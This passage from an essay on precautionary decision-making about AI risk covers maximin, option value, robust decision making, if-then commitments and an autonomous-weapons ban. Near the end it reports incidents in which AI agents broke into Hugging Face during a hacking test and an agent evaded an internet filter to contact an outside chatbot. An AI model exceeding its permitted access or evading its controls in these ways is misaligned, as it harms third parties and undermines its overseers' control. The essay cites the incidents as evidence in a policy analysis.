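- The risky option has an outcome they could hardly accept.

He adds that the threat must be realistic. Hopster observes that scholars who disagree on almost everything else about precaution accept this requirement. But deciding which threats are realistic still takes a rough judgement of probability.

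*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the best-known objection to a strong precautionary principle, which tells governments to avoid anything that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. Sunstein argues that this gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Restricting AI, for example, might delay medical discoveries or let a less careful country take the lead. He suggests that people think the principle works because they notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than the dangers of going without it.

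Gardiner's version mostly survives this objection because it applies only when people would give up little by being cautious, but this also means it applies to fewer cases. In a later article, Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst AI scenarios could mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. Measures such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities therefore fit Gardiner's second condition much better than a halt to AI development does.

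Following maximin for many dangers at once could also be ruinous. Sunstein imagines a society that faces dozens of potential catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and other serious hazards that are up to 90% likely. It might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the others. He also notes that supporters of precaution once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as leading examples, and that both examples now look badly out of date. Even so, he accepts strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be unwise to wait and learn more.

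*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's whole project, arguing that no single decision rule can capture what it means to be cautious. The table gives this some support, because it shows maximin and minimax regret recommending different policies, and Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both as forms of precaution.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

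Governments are rarely completely ignorant, and a range is sometimes enough to settle a decision. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having even at the low end of the range.

When the range doesn't settle the matter, a government can use the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, put on a formal footing in 1989. It starts with a set $C$ of probability distributions. For each option $f$, it finds the expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set:

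$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP$$

It then chooses the option with the highest $J$.

Every option in the table costs more if dangerous AI arrives early, so the least favourable probability is always the top of the range. For a range of 1% to 20%, the staged plan is best, with a cost of 11.8 compared with 16 for full preparation and 20 for waiting. For a range of 1% to 60%, full preparation is slightly better than the staged plan, at 28 compared with 29.4. For a range of 0 to 100%, the rule becomes the same as guarding against the worst case.

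Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must choose as if following this rule. The most distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and someone is indifferent between a £100 bet on red and a £100 bet on black. If they toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, their chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. Under the axiom, they must consider the coin toss at least as good as either bet.

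The rule is less extreme than maximin, but under it the debate is about the highest probability in the range. An activist who wants full preparation only has to persuade people that 60% is possible, because lower estimates can't then change the result.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for pessimism that people often confuse: nobody can assign a precise probability, and bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known. A government that is cautious only because the probability is uncertain should become less cautious as research narrows the range of plausible probabilities, while one that gives bad outcomes extra weight might not.

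### The value of keeping options open

The staged plan costs a little now and leaves the larger decision until later. If the chance of an early arrival is 20%, the expected costs are 16 for full preparation, 20 for waiting and 11.8 for stages. The staged plan therefore saves 4.2 compared with full preparation, the better of the other two. Economists call this saving option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that option value can justify postponing an irreversible project, such as flooding a valley, even if going ahead now has a positive expected value.

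The same reasoning applies to a company that is thinking of publishing an AI model for anyone to download. Once people have copies, the company can't take them back. Suppose publication is worth 10 if the model is safe and loses 60 if it isn't, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't safe. Publishing now has an expected value of

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 60 = 3.$$

If the company waits a year, publication will be worth only 8, but the company will know whether the model is safe and can publish only if it is. Waiting therefore has an expected value of $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$. This is more than twice the expected value of publishing now, although publishing now is still better than never publishing.

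The result depends on learning something during the delay. If the year of testing revealed nothing, the company would face the same decision with a smaller benefit. Delay can also have irreversible effects. A competitor may use the year to take the lead, and a patient may die for lack of a drug that the model would have helped discover.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Deep uncertainty means that people don't know or can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for this situation called robust decision making. Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the best policy under it. Lempert's method starts with possible policies and looks for the conditions in which each one fails:

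1. The people involved list their options, the outcomes they care about and the uncertainties that might matter. They don't need to agree on any probabilities.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They identify the conditions that make a promising option do badly.
4. Decision-makers compare the options, and consider whether the conditions that defeat each one are likely enough to worry about.
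5. They design a new option that fixes the weakness, and test it in the same way.

The US Bureau of Reclamation used this approach in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, whose future flow depends on a changing climate that nobody can predict precisely.

We can do a very small version of this with the table, where the uncertain quantities are the chance of an early arrival and the reliability of the trigger.

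| Chance that the trigger works | Staged plan is cheapest if the chance of an early arrival is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5–50% |
| 90% | 6–36% |
| 80% | 7–28% |
| 50% | 11–17% |
| Below 37.5% | Never |

The staged plan works well even when people disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, but poorly if its trigger is unreliable. Adding a second trigger can help. If two triggers each work 80% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 96% of the time, which is just enough for the plan to remain the minimax-regret choice. But if both rely on tests that the same company runs, they could easily fail together.

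Robust decision making mainly helps by letting people ask a narrower question, such as whether a particular trigger would work, before they try to agree on the chance of catastrophe. It still requires judgement, because someone has to choose which assumptions to test. And if a plan succeeds in 90% of the simulations, that doesn't mean it has a 90% chance of succeeding in reality.

### Is it worse to prepare too late or too early?

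People who want governments to plan for early AGI often argue that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues give both sides of this debate. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have trained experts and built testing facilities sooner than necessary, but both would still be useful.

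Critics reply that acting too early does more harm than it appears to, because the harm is spread out and hard to see. Badly designed rules favour big companies that can afford lawyers. They can also stop people from using AI for defence or from sharing models openly, which would concentrate power in a few companies. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument from unequal harms could justify almost any amount of spending, since every extra precaution might prevent a catastrophe.

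The two sides disagree partly about one number in the table, the loss of 10 from full preparation if dangerous AI arrives late. If that number were 30 and the others stayed the same, full preparation would have the lowest expected loss only when the chance of early arrival was above 79%, instead of 50%. Someone who thinks early arrival is very likely could therefore still oppose full preparation because they expect the preparation itself to do a lot of damage.

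Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that would be useful in many futures. Governments need people who understand AI, ways to test it and forums for international coordination whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For other policies, they recommend different triggers for action. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can do in tests, because an AI that can help to design a dangerous pathogen is a problem before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until AI measurably affects jobs, but governments must set up the programmes and find the money in advance.

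This advice is sensible, but it covers only the easy cases, such as better testing, which almost everyone can support. Measures such as limits on training new models are harder to decide on because they would be very valuable in some futures and very costly in others.

### Resilience or restriction?

In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development. They argue that to keep powerful AI away from dangerous people, governments would have to control knowledge that spreads easily and computing that keeps getting cheaper. If governments succeeded, the world would depend on a few companies and models, and a single flaw could affect everyone.

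They recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in software, but programmers can use the same tools to find and fix them first. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether a terrorist got the design from an AI system or a textbook.

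Resilience is particularly useful when triggers are unreliable. Suppose very cheap measures reduce the cost of a failed trigger from 103 to 70. The staged plan would then remain the minimax-regret choice even if the trigger worked 87% of the time instead of 95%.

But resilience can't help people recover from extinction or from a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Defences can also take longer to build than attacks. A virus can spread around the world in weeks, while factories need months to produce a new vaccine in large quantities. People who put substantial probability on such catastrophes have good reason to want some restrictions as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most persuasive to those who already think these outcomes are very unlikely.

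### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes a way for people who disagree about AI risk to cooperate. A company or government commits to adopting certain safeguards if AI gains a certain ability. In his main example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure customers can't easily get it to do so.

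A sceptic can accept this commitment because it requires little if the ability never appears, and someone who expects the ability next year can accept it because the safeguards will be in place when it does. The commitment also gives both a reason to fund good tests.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two possible triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is far away: an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second could come soon. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its models were leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. However, "leading" work under human supervision may not be the same as substantially automating it, and Anthropic used its own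 models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

Sarma and colleagues are still wary of triggers that start a response automatically. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and reached other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response may depend on things nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would instead use indicators to structure regular reassessment. This avoids tying a government to a badly chosen threshold, but makes it easier for the government to keep reassessing and never act.

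A trigger works only if someone notices that it has been met and then does what they promised. If a company has a 95% chance of noticing a dangerous ability and an 80% chance of then acting on it, the trigger works 76% of the time, far below the 95% that minimax regret requires in the table.

Anthropic's commitments show why the second part is difficult. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the most advanced AI could end up in worse hands. But companies are most tempted to skip precautions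 when competition is close, so the change removed the promise from the situations in which it would have mattered most.

Companies sometimes pause without having promised to. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI's pauses were larger. During a July test of their hacking abilities, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks.

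In September an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

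These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Yudkowsky's argument, because a leading company did stop valuable work after a warning. But both pauses followed incidents, and in July other people noticed the attack first. A plan that depends on incidents works only if the first serious one is small enough to survive.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. On 7 August, before releasing the model, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the level on 1 September and limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI acted before it had proof, in line with the 11% calculation, but it also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what to do about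 the result. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could make their triggers more reliable if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

### Banning autonomous weapons before anyone knows their effects

Governments face a similar choice about autonomous weapons. They could ban the weapons now, wait to see what harm they do, or prepare a treaty and adopt it when there is clear evidence of danger. The last option resembles the staged plan. The expert group has until 2028 to develop an instrument, which could give governments a text to adopt.

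A good trigger is hard to find, though. The first documented case of a machine choosing to kill a person would be an obvious candidate, but outsiders probably could not confirm it. A massacre by a swarm of drones would be much easier to recognise, but by then the weapons would be in mass production. Without a reliable trigger, the staged plan in the table is no longer an option, and full preparation beats waiting if the chance of an early arrival is above one in seven. The real costs of a weapons ban would be different, but governments that plan to wait for evidence should still check first that they would be able to see it.

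One argument for an early ban is that it is easier to reverse than the spread of autonomous weapons. Countries can leave a treaty, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to do with the ban on anti-personnel mines in 2025. Recovering millions of cheap drones and the software that guides them is much harder. But those withdrawals also show that a ban may fail when countries feel threatened, which is when they would most want to use the weapons.

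In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them on a large scale, which is a precedent for acting early. Gardiner's second condition held fairly well there, because most armies had other weapons they valued more. It doesn't hold for all autonomous weapons. A navy would lose a lot by giving up the guns that protect its ships from missiles. Sunstein's objection applies to those guns, because banning them would endanger the crews. An army facing heavy jamming would also be reluctant to give up drones that can find tanks without a radio link.

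Governments could instead divide the problem by type of weapon. They could ban weapons that select people as targets, as the Red Cross proposes, and allow those that only shoot down missiles. This would avoid the largest known drawback of a general ban and still cover the swarms that Stuart Russell's group feared. But compliance would be difficult to verify, because new software could turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people. Armies that expect to fight large numbers of infantry would object even to this narrower ban, so Gardiner's second condition wouldn't fully hold either.
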